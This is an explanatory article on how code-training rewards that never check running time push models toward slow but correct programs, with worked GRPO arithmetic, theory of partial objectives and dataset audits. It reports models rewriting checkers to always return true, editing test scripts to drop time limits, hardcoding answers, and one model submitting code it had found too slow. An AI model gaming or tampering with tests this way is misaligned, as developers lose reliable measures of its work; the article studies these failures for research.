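# Reward hacking by omission: how tests that never check running time can train models to write slow but correct code

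## How do tests become a reward when a model is trained to write code?

Reward hacking by omission happens when training moves an AI model towards behaviour that lacks a wanted quality because the reward never measures that quality. For example, developers train a model to write code by running its programs against tests and rewarding the ones that pass. If the tests check the answers but don't meaningfully limit running time, a program that takes minutes on a large input can get the same reward as one that takes a fraction of a second.

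"Reward hacking" is the broader term for a model obtaining a high reward through behaviour its developers did not want. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trace it to rewards that capture only part of the intended behaviour. It often involves a trick, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and prints stored answers. Reward hacking "by omission" involves no trick, because a slow but correct program does compute the right answer. It only lacks the speed that the model's developers wanted but did not measure.

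### From a problem to a verdict

Most of the direct evidence comes from competitive programming, in which contestants solve programming puzzles within a set time. Each problem statement describes an input (a list of numbers, say), the output the program should print, and usually how large the input can get. In the standard training method, the model generates a program, hidden test cases check it, and solutions that pass earn a reward (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*).

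A training step starts with the model writing several complete attempts at a problem, called rollouts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, draw 16 rollouts per problem, and so do Zheng and colleagues. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. One may sort a list first, another may loop over everything, and some will contain bugs.

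The programs then run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where untrusted code can run without harming the host machine. Programming contests for people also use sandboxes. *Judging Notes*, a rulebook for contestants, describes a system that compiles each submission and runs it on undisclosed inputs in a sandbox, which also gives everyone equal conditions.

Each check in the sandbox is a unit test, which pairs one input with a way to tell whether the output is right. A stress test has the same form, but its input is large enough that an inefficient program exceeds the time or memory limit. Chambon and colleagues call stress tests "optimization tests" and keep them separate from ordinary correctness tests.

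The time limit is the longest a program may run on a single test. Kattis' *List of possible judgements*, a help page from a website that judges programming problems, gives an example with a limit of two seconds and three tests. A program that takes 1.94, 1.28 and 1.74 seconds is within the limit, but one that takes 0.01, 2.04 and 0.74 seconds fails, although its total time is much lower. So the time limit gives only a pass or fail on each test, and all times under the limit count the same.

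A judge can return several verdicts, whose names vary a little between systems:

- Accepted: the program finished within the limits on every test and gave the right output.
- Wrong answer: it finished in time, but the output was incorrect.
- Run-time error: it crashed.
- Time limit exceeded, or timeout: it was still running when the time ran out, and the judge stopped it.
- Memory limit exceeded: it tried to use more memory than the problem allows.

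Judges usually run a program on one test at a time. According to Kattis' *How judging works*, the site starts the program afresh for each test, in a fixed order, and stops at the first error, so the verdict describes only that error. A program that timed out may also have been wrong, since the judge never checks the output of a program it had to stop, and one that gave a wrong answer may also have been too slow for a larger test later in the order.

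For their experiments Zheng and colleagues sort the tests by input size, stop at the first failure, and group the failures. A resource-limit failure is a program that exceeds the time or memory limit after passing the smaller tests. A correctness failure is a wrong answer or a crash within the limits. (They keep a separate label for output that the sandbox cannot parse at all.)

### From a verdict to a reward

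Most of this detail is lost when the verdicts are turned into a number. The reward is usually all or nothing. *Ring-lite* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, uses a reward of 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Some groups use -1 for failure instead of 0. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short teaching version of such a reward, in which a run that exceeds three seconds scores 0, the same as a run that fails a test.

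*Magistral* (2025), which describes the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, gives enough detail to follow the reward calculation from start to finish. A response in the wrong format gets 0. One in the right format gets 0.1 and goes on to grading. The verifier extracts the code and picks 20 tests at random, using the same 20 for all attempts at a problem. Each test has a time limit of four seconds and a memory limit of 300 MB. A program that passes all 20 earns another 0.9. The reward is adjusted slightly for very long responses and for mixing languages, but not for running time, so a program that takes 3.9 seconds on every test earns the same 0.9 as one that takes a hundredth of a second. The random draw also matters a little, because if a problem has only one or two large tests among many small ones, they may not be among the 20.

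An alternative is to set the reward equal to the share of tests passed. Li and colleagues compared this partial rule with the all-or-nothing rule and found that it gave no reliable gain in final performance. One of their examples shows how the partial rule can reward slow code. The problem gives a grid of whole numbers and asks, for each cell, for the remainder when the product of all the other cells is divided by 12,345. One rollout used a brute-force method that relied on dividing very large integers, and it passed 84% of the tests before it hit the time limit. It gets 0.84 under the partial rule and 0 under the all-or-nothing rule, though it gets 0 only because the suite contained a test large enough to make it time out.

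### From a reward to a changed model

Most of these studies train models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same problem. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops this model and uses the group's scores to estimate the expected reward, or baseline, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model.

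A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose 4 of 16 programs pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing program has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failing one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that the text of the passing rollouts becomes somewhat more likely and the text of the failing ones somewhat less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the general rule as reinforcing what scores above the group mean and suppressing what scores below it. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can shift these probabilities, and training repeats the step thousands of times with new rollouts.

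Li and colleagues also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which puts problems on the same scale whether their scores vary widely or narrowly. Chambon and colleagues omit this division, citing earlier work that found it can bias training depending on how hard a problem is.

In all of them, if every rollout in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so *Magistral* filters such groups out. The advantage also depends only on the reward in all of them, so two passing programs in the same group get the same advantage, however different their running times. In the group above, a fast program and a slow one that both pass would each get +0.75.

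### Why small inputs hide slow programs

A simple problem shows how much slower a correct program can be: given a list of n numbers, count the pairs whose sum is below some target.

The obvious brute-force program checks every pair and is easy to write correctly. A list of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or roughly n²/2, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the work.

A better program sorts the list first, then looks at the smallest and largest numbers. If their sum is too big, the largest number cannot pair with anything that remains, so the program drops it. If the sum is below the target, the smallest number pairs with everything that remains, so the program adds all those pairs to the count at once and drops the smallest number. With the list 1, 3, 4, 8 and a target of 8, it drops the 8 (1 + 8 is too big), counts two pairs for the 1, then one pair for the 3, for a total of three. Every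 comparison removes one number, so this part takes at most n steps. Sorting takes more, about n·log n steps, where log n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. For a list of 200,000 numbers, log n is only about 18.

Converting steps into seconds requires a speed. The USACO Guide, a study site for the USA Computing Olympiad, suggests 100 million operations a second as a conservative figure. At that rate, the two programs compare roughly as follows:

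| Numbers in the list | Checking every pair | Sorting first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00005 seconds | 0.00001 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.005 seconds | 0.0001 seconds |
| 20,000 | 2 seconds | 0.003 seconds |
| 200,000 | 200 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

At n = 100 both programs finish almost instantly, and no practical time limit would separate them. At n = 200,000 the slow program takes more than three minutes and the fast one a fraction of a second. Under a two-second limit, the slow program starts to fail only above about n = 20,000. The exact threshold depends on the machine, but it rises more slowly than the machine's speed because the work grows with the square of the list's length. According to the guide, a grading server may run five times as many operations a second, which would raise the threshold only to about 45,000.

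### Three ways to leave speed unchecked

The same pair of programs shows how a test suite can fail to check speed even when, on paper, it has a time limit.

If the tests have no time limit, the slow program can take 200 seconds to process a list of 200,000 numbers and still pass, because it prints the right count. Training can hardly work like this for long, because a program stuck in an endless loop would occupy the sandbox forever. According to the contestants' manual for DOMjudge, a judging system for programming contests, a timeout may mean either an endless loop or a solution that is not efficient enough. A time limit can therefore catch both problems, but developers who set one only to stop endless loops may make it too long to catch many inefficient programs.

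A time limit can be too generous to reject slow code. Suppose the largest list in the suite has 40,000 numbers, and the slow program needs about eight seconds to process it. A two-second limit would reject the program, but a ten-second limit would accept it, even though the input is large enough to show that it is slow. A uniform limit makes this mistake easy, since the right limit differs from problem to problem. *Magistral* allows four seconds on every test, so checking every pair would work for lists of up to about 28,000 numbers.

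A stricter time limit does not help when inputs are small. If the largest list has 1,000 numbers, the slow program finishes in 5 milliseconds, so it would still pass if the limit were cut from two seconds to 20 milliseconds. Rejecting it would require a limit below 5 milliseconds, and timing is unreliable at that scale. Chambon and colleagues warn that disturbances of tens of milliseconds can dominate when tests are this short. The test therefore needs a larger input. Their measurements suggest that tests often finish too quickly for a time limit to matter. On the problems they selected from DeepMind's Code Contests, a widely used collection, the original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, and 99% took no more than 0.463 seconds. Programs would almost never reach a two-second limit.

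Any sufficiently long list can stress-test a program that counts pairs, but other programs are slow only on particular arrangements of the input. The USACO Guide lists one of Java's built-in sorting functions as needing about n² steps in the worst case, so a program that relies on it might handle a huge random list quickly and still time out on one arranged to make it slow. Kattis tells its users that catching a bad solution sometimes takes a very carefully made test.

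## How can a missing time check favour slow programs, and is that reward hacking?

A test suite that cannot detect slowness rewards a correct slow program as much as a correct fast one. This alone does not push a model towards slow code, because training reinforces both equally. Slow programs become more common only if they earn more reward on average than fast ones, which under a pass-or-fail reward means being correct more often.

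Slow programs are often easier to get right, because a brute-force program can follow the problem statement literally, while an efficient one depends on an insight that may be wrong. Zheng and colleagues, who trained models on looser and stricter versions of the same tests, give an example. Horizontal bars on a grid fall one row at a time until something blocks them, and the program must find where each bar stops. A model trained only on small tests first tried to compute every final position in a single pass. When that gave wrong answers, it wrote a program that moved the bars down row by row until nothing changed. All five of its attempts passed. A model trained on the full tests kept trying to fix its single-pass method, and all five of its attempts gave wrong answers.

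### The arithmetic of one group

Suppose a model writes 16 programs for one problem. Eight use brute force, and six of those compute the right answers. The other eight use an efficient method, which is harder to get right, and only three of them are correct. (The numbers are invented.)

Under a loose reward, which counts only small tests, all nine correct programs pass. The average reward is 9/16 = 0.5625, so each passing program has an advantage of +0.4375 and each failing one −0.5625. Under a strict reward, the six correct brute-force programs time out and only three programs pass. The average falls to 0.1875, and the advantages become +0.8125 and −0.1875. Adding them up by method gives:

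| | Brute force (8 rollouts, 6 correct) | Efficient method (8 rollouts, 3 correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Loose reward | 6 × 0.4375 − 2 × 0.5625 = **+1.5** | 3 × 0.4375 − 5 × 0.5625 = **−1.5** |
| Strict reward | 8 × (−0.1875) = **−1.5** | 3 × 0.8125 − 5 × 0.1875 = **+1.5** |

The sums matter if the model picks a plan at some point in the rollout, say in a sentence of its reasoning. Each rollout's advantage makes the plan in that rollout more or less likely, and the sum is the net effect on the choice between the two plans. Here the loose reward shifts the model towards brute force by exactly as much as the strict reward shifts it away.

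A short formula covers other cases. If a group has b brute-force rollouts that pass at rate p_b, and e efficient ones that pass at rate p_e, the brute-force sum is

b·e/(b + e) × (p_b − p_e).

In the example, that is 64/16 × (0.75 − 0.375) = 1.5. If both methods pass equally often, the sum is zero, however slow the brute-force programs are. If the efficient method is easier to get right, perhaps because it is a single call to a library function, the sum is negative and even a loose reward favours fast code. The formula does not include running time, so only the difference in how often the two methods are correct drives the model towards slow programs.

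The first factor is largest when the model uses both methods about equally, and it shrinks as one of them becomes rare. With 14 brute-force rollouts and two efficient ones at the same pass rates, the sum is only about 0.66. If the problem is so easy that every rollout passes, there is no push. So the push should come mainly from problems that the model sometimes fails and on which it still tries both methods.

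Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation, as Li and colleagues do, changes their sizes but not their signs. The sums become about ±3.0 under the loose reward and ±3.8 under the strict one.

This arithmetic uses fixed pass rates, but they change as training makes the model better at each method. If the efficient method's pass rate catches up with that of brute force, training will stop favouring brute force. However, efficient attempts may become rare before then, leaving the model few successes to learn from. The arithmetic doesn't show which will happen first.

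### Where training would end in an idealised case

A single update says little about the end result. There is a standard formula for that, though it applies to a simplified kind of training in which the developers subtract a penalty from the reward as the model drifts away from its starting point. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best possible model under this scheme is

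π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(y)/β).

Here x is the problem and y is a program. π₀ is the probability that the starting model writes y, π* is the probability that the trained model writes y, and R(y) is the reward for y. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

When a fast program and a slow program both pass, training multiplies their starting probabilities by the same factor, exp(1/β), so their ratio doesn't change. If the starting model wrote the fast program three times as often as the slow one, the trained model does too.

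A method is different because it covers many programs, some right and some wrong. If a share p of its programs pass, the method's total probability grows by a factor of p·exp(1/β) + (1 − p) before rescaling, and this factor is larger for methods that pass more often. For the example above, where the two methods start at 50% each, the formula gives these shares of brute force:

| Penalty β | Loose reward | Strict reward |
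|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 23% |
| Close to 0 | 67% | 0% |

In the loose column, the share of brute-force programs levels off at two thirds. When the penalty is almost zero, the formula removes every failing program and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions, and six of the nine passing programs used brute force.

Zheng and colleagues use the same formula to reason about partial credit for passing some of the tests, but they warn that they are not claiming GRPO behaves this way. Their own training has no KL penalty. Without one, the share of brute force need not stop at two thirds, and each new group of rollouts raises it as long as brute force passes more often. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change reasonably well but its size poorly.

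### When a strict reward teaches nothing

Stress tests can fail in the opposite way. Suppose the problem is harder and none of the eight efficient programs is correct. Six brute-force programs still compute the right answers but time out under the strict reward. All 16 rollouts score 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

The loose reward does give a signal here, but it pushes the model in the wrong direction, towards brute force. Six of the 16 programs pass, and the brute-force sum rises to 6 × 0.625 − 2 × 0.375 = +3, twice as large as before.

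How often this happens depends on luck as well as difficulty. If the model gets the efficient method right in 2% of attempts, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is about 15%, so about 85% of groups are wasted. When only one attempt in a group succeeds, its advantage is +0.94, so training reinforces it strongly. A developer who adds stress tests to problems far beyond a model's ability may therefore get less learning and no faster code.

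### The theory of rewarding only part of what one wants

Speed is one case of a more general problem, in which somebody wants several things and rewards only some of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. A person cares about L attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only J of the L. The person's utility rises with every attribute, and the robot's objective rises with every attribute it includes. A shared constraint, such as limited money or attention, means the attributes cannot all keep rising, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot then improves its objective as far as it can.

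Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could give up a little of it and spend the freed resources on an attribute the objective includes. This would raise the objective, so the state would not be final.

The lowest value might be tolerable, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which the result is disastrous. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. (Formally, for every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) The person then ends up as badly off as one cares to specify, whichever attributes the objective mentions. Given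 some technical assumptions, diminishing returns satisfy the first condition. In the paper's example, a recommendation system optimises advertising revenue and the quality of engagement while ignoring the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility rises at first and then falls.

How much of this carries over to code? Let the two attributes be correctness, which the reward measures, and speed, which it doesn't.

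Correctness and efficiency compete only on some problems. A model has limited skill and a limited number of words in which to reason, so on a hard problem, trying to write an efficient algorithm may make its program less correct. On an easy problem, it can write a program that is both correct and efficient.

The pass rate also cannot rise above 100%, whereas the robot in the theorem can always increase its objective. Once the model solves a problem every time, giving up more speed does not raise its reward.

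Even a loose test suite also rules out the slowest programs, because a program must still finish its small tests. If the largest input has 1,000 numbers and the time limit is two seconds, a program can check every pair in time. Checking every group of four would take about 41 billion steps, or nearly seven minutes at 100 million steps a second.

More speed may not always be better. A contest judge gives no extra credit to a program that finishes in a tenth of the allowed time. Developers of ordinary software may care about further speedups, but less and less as the program gets faster.

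So the theorem's conclusion, that the neglected quality collapses completely, does not follow for code. But the step in the proof does apply wherever speed and correctness compete. A learner that can gain rewarded correctness by giving up unrewarded speed will do so. The 16 rollouts above are a small example of this.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can do better by revising the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that matter most in the current state. This guarantees improvement under further assumptions, including that the robot wastes nothing and does not move too fast between revisions. In code training, the equivalent would be to watch for slow programs and add large tests when they appear.

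Economists had studied this problem much earlier, in the design of pay. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. In their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. If the tasks compete for attention, a bonus for the measurable one draws effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect whatever the test leaves out. When the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer does best to pay a flat wage and rely on the worker to do a reasonable job. The conflict disappears if the tasks support each other.

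*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), one of several works that connect this literature to AI, describes specifying rewards as closely related to the problem of an employer who cannot fully observe what a worker does. The parallel is useful but limited, because an employee weighs pay against effort when choosing how to spend the day, while a training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well and the model need not weigh anything. The economists' remedy doesn't transfer easily either, because a flat reward gives every rollout an advantage of zero and trains nothing. The nearest equivalent is probably weaker training, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

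### Does it count as reward hacking?

Whether training that favours slow but correct code counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Some researchers define reward hacking by comparing two reward functions, some by comparing a model before and after training, and others by what a program does to get past its tests.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, take the first route. They compare the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with the proxy reward used in training. Write J₁(π) for the average true reward of a policy π (a way of behaving, here a model's habits in writing programs) and J₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

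J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, π′ is better by the true reward and π is better by the proxy. In one of their examples, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the true reward. If it counts only the attic, it can do so. Cleaning the attic alone then scores one point to none against cleaning the other two rooms by the proxy, but one point to two by the true reward.

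Suppose the strict reward is the true reward and the loose reward is the proxy. With the pass rates from the earlier example, a model that always uses brute force scores 0.75 under the loose reward and 0 under the strict one. A model that always uses the efficient method scores 0.375 under both. The two rewards rank the models in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If both methods were correct equally often, the loose reward would score the two models equally. A tie does not count as a reversal, so these two models would not make the pair hackable.

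But a small change can break a tie. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equally. In the test-suite case, if the efficient model in the tie becomes slightly buggier, the loose reward ranks it below the brute-force model, while the strict reward still ranks it above.

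By this standard, practically every test suite that omits something is hackable, so the label gives a developer limited information. The authors call their definition "arguably too strict". Hackability describes what a reward permits, and they stress that it is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different threshold for reward hacking. The proxy must first be correlated with the true reward in the behaviour of some base policy, such as the starting model, and optimising the proxy must then lead to a lower true reward than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition and describes it as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

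In the running example, three of the starting model's 16 programs, or 19%, pass the strict tests. In the idealised limit of loose training, every program passes the small tests and one third are efficient, so 33% pass the strict tests. The share of brute-force programs rises from 50% to 67%, but the model still does better on the true reward because training also eliminates buggy programs. On this definition, that outcome is not reward hacking. It would be reward hacking if training continued until the model wrote only brute-force programs, because the strict pass rate would then fall to zero.

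Without a time check, a model can improve less than it would have under strict tests, without becoming worse than it was at the start. This missed improvement seems worth distinguishing from a real decline, and neither shows up in the training reward.

Zheng and colleagues take a broad view of reward hacking. They describe a model that learns to exploit an imperfect reward, and they call their experiments, in which small tests let inefficient programs pass, a controlled form of that problem. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) also defines reward hacking broadly, as the exploitation of flaws, ambiguities or unintended shortcuts in a reward. Interference with the reward mechanism itself is just one of its six categories, and another is behaviour that satisfies the letter of a specification while violating its intent.

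### The narrower use: defeating the task

Other researchers reserve the term "reward hacking" for programs that get past the tests without solving the problem. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) count a rollout as hacking when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. This definition could cover slow code, but their task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and their true reward checks only whether the expression is valid and hits that target. In the hacks they observed, one model rewrote the checking function to always return "true", and another changed the target to a number it could reach.

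Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, draw the line more explicitly. They gave AI agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and let them read and edit the test files. They sort what they found into three categories:

- Hardcoded test cases: the program contains the expected answers to particular tests, or reads them from the test file. They count this as reward hacking.
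- Modified testing procedure: the agent changes the tests or the script that runs them. They count this as reward hacking too, except when an agent merely deletes the files after passing, which they class as other misaligned behaviour.
- Heuristic solutions: the program has some structure but does not solve the problem in general. One program tried every possibility for inputs of up to three items and printed 0 for anything larger. They call this misaligned behaviour but stop short of calling it reward hacking.

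A correct but inefficient program belongs to none of these. Gabor and colleagues count it as a legitimate attempt.

They classed one run by Google's Gemini agent as reward hacking because the agent edited the test script in a way that removed the limit on running time, even though its solution was correct under the original script. By contrast, a slow program that passes because nobody set a time limit would be legitimate.

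It makes sense to reserve the term "reward hacking" for cheating, because a hard-coded answer is useless to anyone who wants the problem solved, while a brute-force program solves it and may be all that a user with small inputs needs. The two also need different responses, since developers can look for cheating and penalise it, but they fix a missing requirement by adding it to the tests. Calling both reward hacking may lead people to look for bad intentions when the fault is in the tests.

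However, "knowingly" is a hard standard to apply, and the field hasn't applied it consistently. Gabor and colleagues themselves cite GenProg, a system that improved programs by simulated evolution, as perhaps the earliest recorded instance of reward hacking in programming. Asked to produce a sorted list, it returned an empty one, because the check looked only at whether the output was in order. GenProg could not have done this knowingly. The check left out a requirement and the search found a program that didn't meet it, which is very close to what happens with slow code. The remaining difference is that a slow program, unlike GenProg's, still gives a useful answer.

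### What the prompt asked for

Much of the dispute depends on what the model was told. If a prompt gives no time limit and no bound on the input, a brute-force program meets every stated requirement. The developers wanted speed but neither asked for it nor measured it, so calling the program a hack blames the model for missing a requirement it was never given.

Contest problems usually state a time limit. A prompt that Zheng and colleagues reproduce sets a limit of two seconds and allows up to 100,000 boxes of sweets. It asks how many runs of neighbouring boxes hold a total that divides evenly among M children. Checking every run would mean about five billion checks, which would take at least 50 seconds at 100 million steps a second, so brute force clearly breaks the stated limit. If the reward comes from tests with only a hundred boxes, a brute-force program gets full marks despite violating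 the instructions. That is much closer to the narrow sense of reward hacking, because the reward no longer matches the written task.

One of their transcripts goes further. The task is to find the largest palindrome with n digits that is divisible by k, where n can be as large as 100,000. A model trained only on small tests wrote a program that starts from the largest palindrome and works downwards. It then ran the program on a 100,000-digit case of its own making, and the run hit a 60-second timeout. The model's reasoning notes that the approach "is too slow for large inputs", and then it submitted the program anyway. All five of its attempts at this problem timed out in the evaluation. A model trained on the full tests met the same timeout in the transcript printed beside it, and switched to a method that handles 100,000 digits in about half a second. (It was hardly reliable, though: only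 one of its five attempts passed.)

So the first model had evidence that its program was too slow, and its training had never penalised slow code. Whether this is "knowingly defeating the task" is still debatable. The model did not hide anything or touch the tests, and it may have had no better idea. Many human contestants also hand in slow solutions when they run out of time. But the limits were stated and the model had seen the timeout, so its choice can't be defended by saying that nobody asked for speed.

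### Why transcripts may not reveal it

The palindrome transcript is unusually clear because the model tested its program on a large input and commented on the result. This kind of reward hacking generally leaves much less evidence than cheating does.

Gabor and colleagues used three methods to detect cheating, and humans reviewed the flagged cases. They withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and looked for programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. They checked whether the agent had edited the test files. They also asked language models to read the problem and the final program, then classify the program as reward hacking, a heuristic solution or a legitimate attempt.

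A check for edits cannot catch slow code, because the model edits nothing. Most of the language-model judges did well on the clear cases of cheating. Two of the seven made no mistakes on problems with unambiguous tests, although the whole set had only 12 confirmed cases. But the judges' instructions gave them no reason to flag a slow program. When a submission failed a hidden test because it was inefficient, the GPT-5 judge labelled it legitimate, and the researchers scored that as correct.

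The hidden tests did catch some slow programs. Of 14 submissions that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, seven were reward hacking, three were heuristic solutions, one missed an unusual case and three were correct but too slow. In those three, the largest test happened to be among the hidden ones. They were false alarms for a study of cheating, but they would have been the main result for a developer who cares about speed. Hidden tests can catch slow programs this way only if the suite includes a large input.

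A judge told to look for inefficiency could probably recognise many brute-force programs, but it would struggle to tell why the model wrote them. A model may write brute force because it cannot find a faster method, because training has made it less inclined to look for one, or because it judges that the inputs will be small. The transcript can look the same in all three cases, with a plausible plan, code that does not try to cheat the tests, and a program that passes. The effect of training is a change in how often the model picks such a plan, which a single transcript cannot show. Measuring it requires giving the starting model and the trained model the same problems, running their programs on large inputs, and comparing how often each model's programs time out.

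## Why do so many test suites let slow programs pass?

Contest organisers usually write tests that slow programs fail, but most of those tests never reach the people who train models. Contest sites publish their problems freely but keep many of their tests private. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) describes the lack of tests as one of the main bottlenecks in building datasets of programming problems. Developers therefore make their own tests, usually with methods that produce small inputs.

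### How the large inputs go missing

*Flows* (2023), a paper on combining AI models, describes collecting tests from two popular coding sites. Codeforces showed the hidden tests for many problems, though sometimes only part of them, and LeetCode showed none.

Codeforces also cuts off any test longer than about 400 characters, according to Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. Their paper introduced AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for contest programming, along with the Code Contests collection, usually written CodeContests. The cut-off tends to remove exactly the tests that matter for speed. In the pair-counting problem, 400 characters hold about 65 five-digit numbers, and a brute-force program can check all their pairs in roughly 0.02 milliseconds. A list of 200,000 such numbers takes up 1.2 million characters. (Some problems escape this. If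 the task is to count the primes below n, a very demanding input may be only ten digits long.)

To create more tests, Li, Choi and colleagues altered existing inputs. They flipped bits in binary inputs, randomly raised or lowered whole numbers, and swapped or changed characters in strings. They kept an altered input if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. This method, called mutation, supplied most of the tests. A training problem has on average 2.0 example tests from the problem statement, 14.8 hidden tests and 79.1 generated ones. But none of these changes makes an input much longer. A mutated list of 20 numbers still has about 20 numbers, so a suite can grow almost sixfold without gaining any large tests.

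Mutation can also violate a problem's constraints, for example by increasing a list's stated length without adding any elements. Wang and colleagues checked the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67.1% met the constraints.

Other collections, such as TACO, which has about 26,000 problems, use test inputs written by a language model. Wang and colleagues point out that the model has to write out the whole input, which it cannot do for a graph with a million vertices. Newer collections avoid this limit by using programs, written by the model, that generate the inputs.

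Some problem collections don't come from programming contests. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists KodCode, a fully synthetic set of about 48,400 questions with solutions and tests. Synthetic problems have no official stress tests to recover, so speed gets checked only if whoever generates the tests thinks of it.

### AlphaCode's count of slow programs

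Li, Choi and colleagues knew their tests might miss slow programs and tried to measure how often this happened. They separated false positives, wrong programs that pass the tests, from "slow positives", correct programs that pass even though they would exceed the problem's time or memory limit.

For each test suite, they took 50 random problems that a small version of their model had solved. They read one accepted program for each problem and judged whether it was wrong or too slow. The last column below is the difference between the previous two.

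| Test suite | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or slow | Correct but slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | – | – |
| CodeContests, before additions | 12.4 | 62% | 88% | 26% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% | 42% |

APPS is an older collection of contest-style problems. HumanEval is a set of short handwritten exercises. Most of these exercises have no time limit, so the researchers gave no figure for slowness.

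The additional tests almost eliminated wrong programs but still let many slow ones through. Before the additions, 19 of the 50 accepted programs were correct, and 13 of those were too slow. Afterwards, 48 of the 50 were correct, and 21 of those were too slow. The share of accepted programs that were correct but slow therefore rose from 26% to 42%, with a 95% interval of about 29% to 56% for the final version. This rise does not mean that the new tests favoured slow code, because the slow share of correct programs fell from 68% to 44%, though samples this small leave a lot of room for chance.

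The rows are also not strictly comparable, because the model had a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, 10,000 at each APPS problem and 200 at each HumanEval problem. More attempts make it more likely that a bad program will pass the tests.

The audit covered the CodeContests validation set. The training set's tests are probably weaker, because there are about 96 per problem instead of 204, and the researchers did not filter out poorly tested problems. AlphaCode learned mostly from human submissions, so its developers did not use these tests as a reward, but later projects do. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), for example, applies reinforcement learning to about 12,200 problems derived from the training set.

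More tests do not guarantee more variety either. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) uses CodeContests+, the version of CodeContests rebuilt by Wang and colleagues, and finds that its roughly 100 tests per problem are still too similar.

### Timing the original tests

Four years after AlphaCode, Chambon and colleagues checked whether the tests in the same collection could be used to reward speed. They timed correct Python solutions written by humans on the original tests, then on stress tests they had added.

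| | Original tests | Added stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of input plus output | 18 to 31 characters | 928 characters |
| Average running time | 0.088 seconds | 0.334 seconds |
| 95th percentile | 0.145 seconds | 1.296 seconds |
| 99th percentile | 0.463 seconds | 3.710 seconds |
| Problems where running time separates correct programs | at most 3.8% | 48.2% |

(The range of lengths in the first row covers the collection's example, hidden and generated tests, which have medians of 18, 24 and 31 characters.)

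For the last row, the researchers averaged each correct solution's running time over a problem's tests and measured how much those averages varied. They counted a problem if the variation was at least 0.3 on an outlier-resistant version of the coefficient of variation. Roughly speaking, if correct solutions typically take a second, their averages must differ by at least 0.3 seconds.

The 3.8% figure comes from human solutions that contest judges had already accepted, so hopelessly slow programs should not be among them. It therefore measures how well the tests distinguish an adequate program from a faster one, and a brute-force program might time out on more than 3.8% of the problems. AlphaCode's audit is more direct evidence about programs that should have failed. Still, even a very bad algorithm has little work to do on an input of 20 or 30 characters.

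About half of the problems failed the criterion even with the stress tests. Some of these problems may have only one sensible algorithm, which every competent contestant uses. Also, not all of the added tests were large, because the generator programs produced edge cases and sample-like inputs too.

### Cutting tests to save computing time

Large tests take more computing time, and training runs them on an enormous number of programs. One training step with 128 problems and eight attempts at each produces 1,024 programs. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training Nvidia models on both mathematics and code. With 64 parallel workers, checking 1,024 programs took 552.4 seconds, compared with 3.9 seconds for 1,024 mathematical answers.

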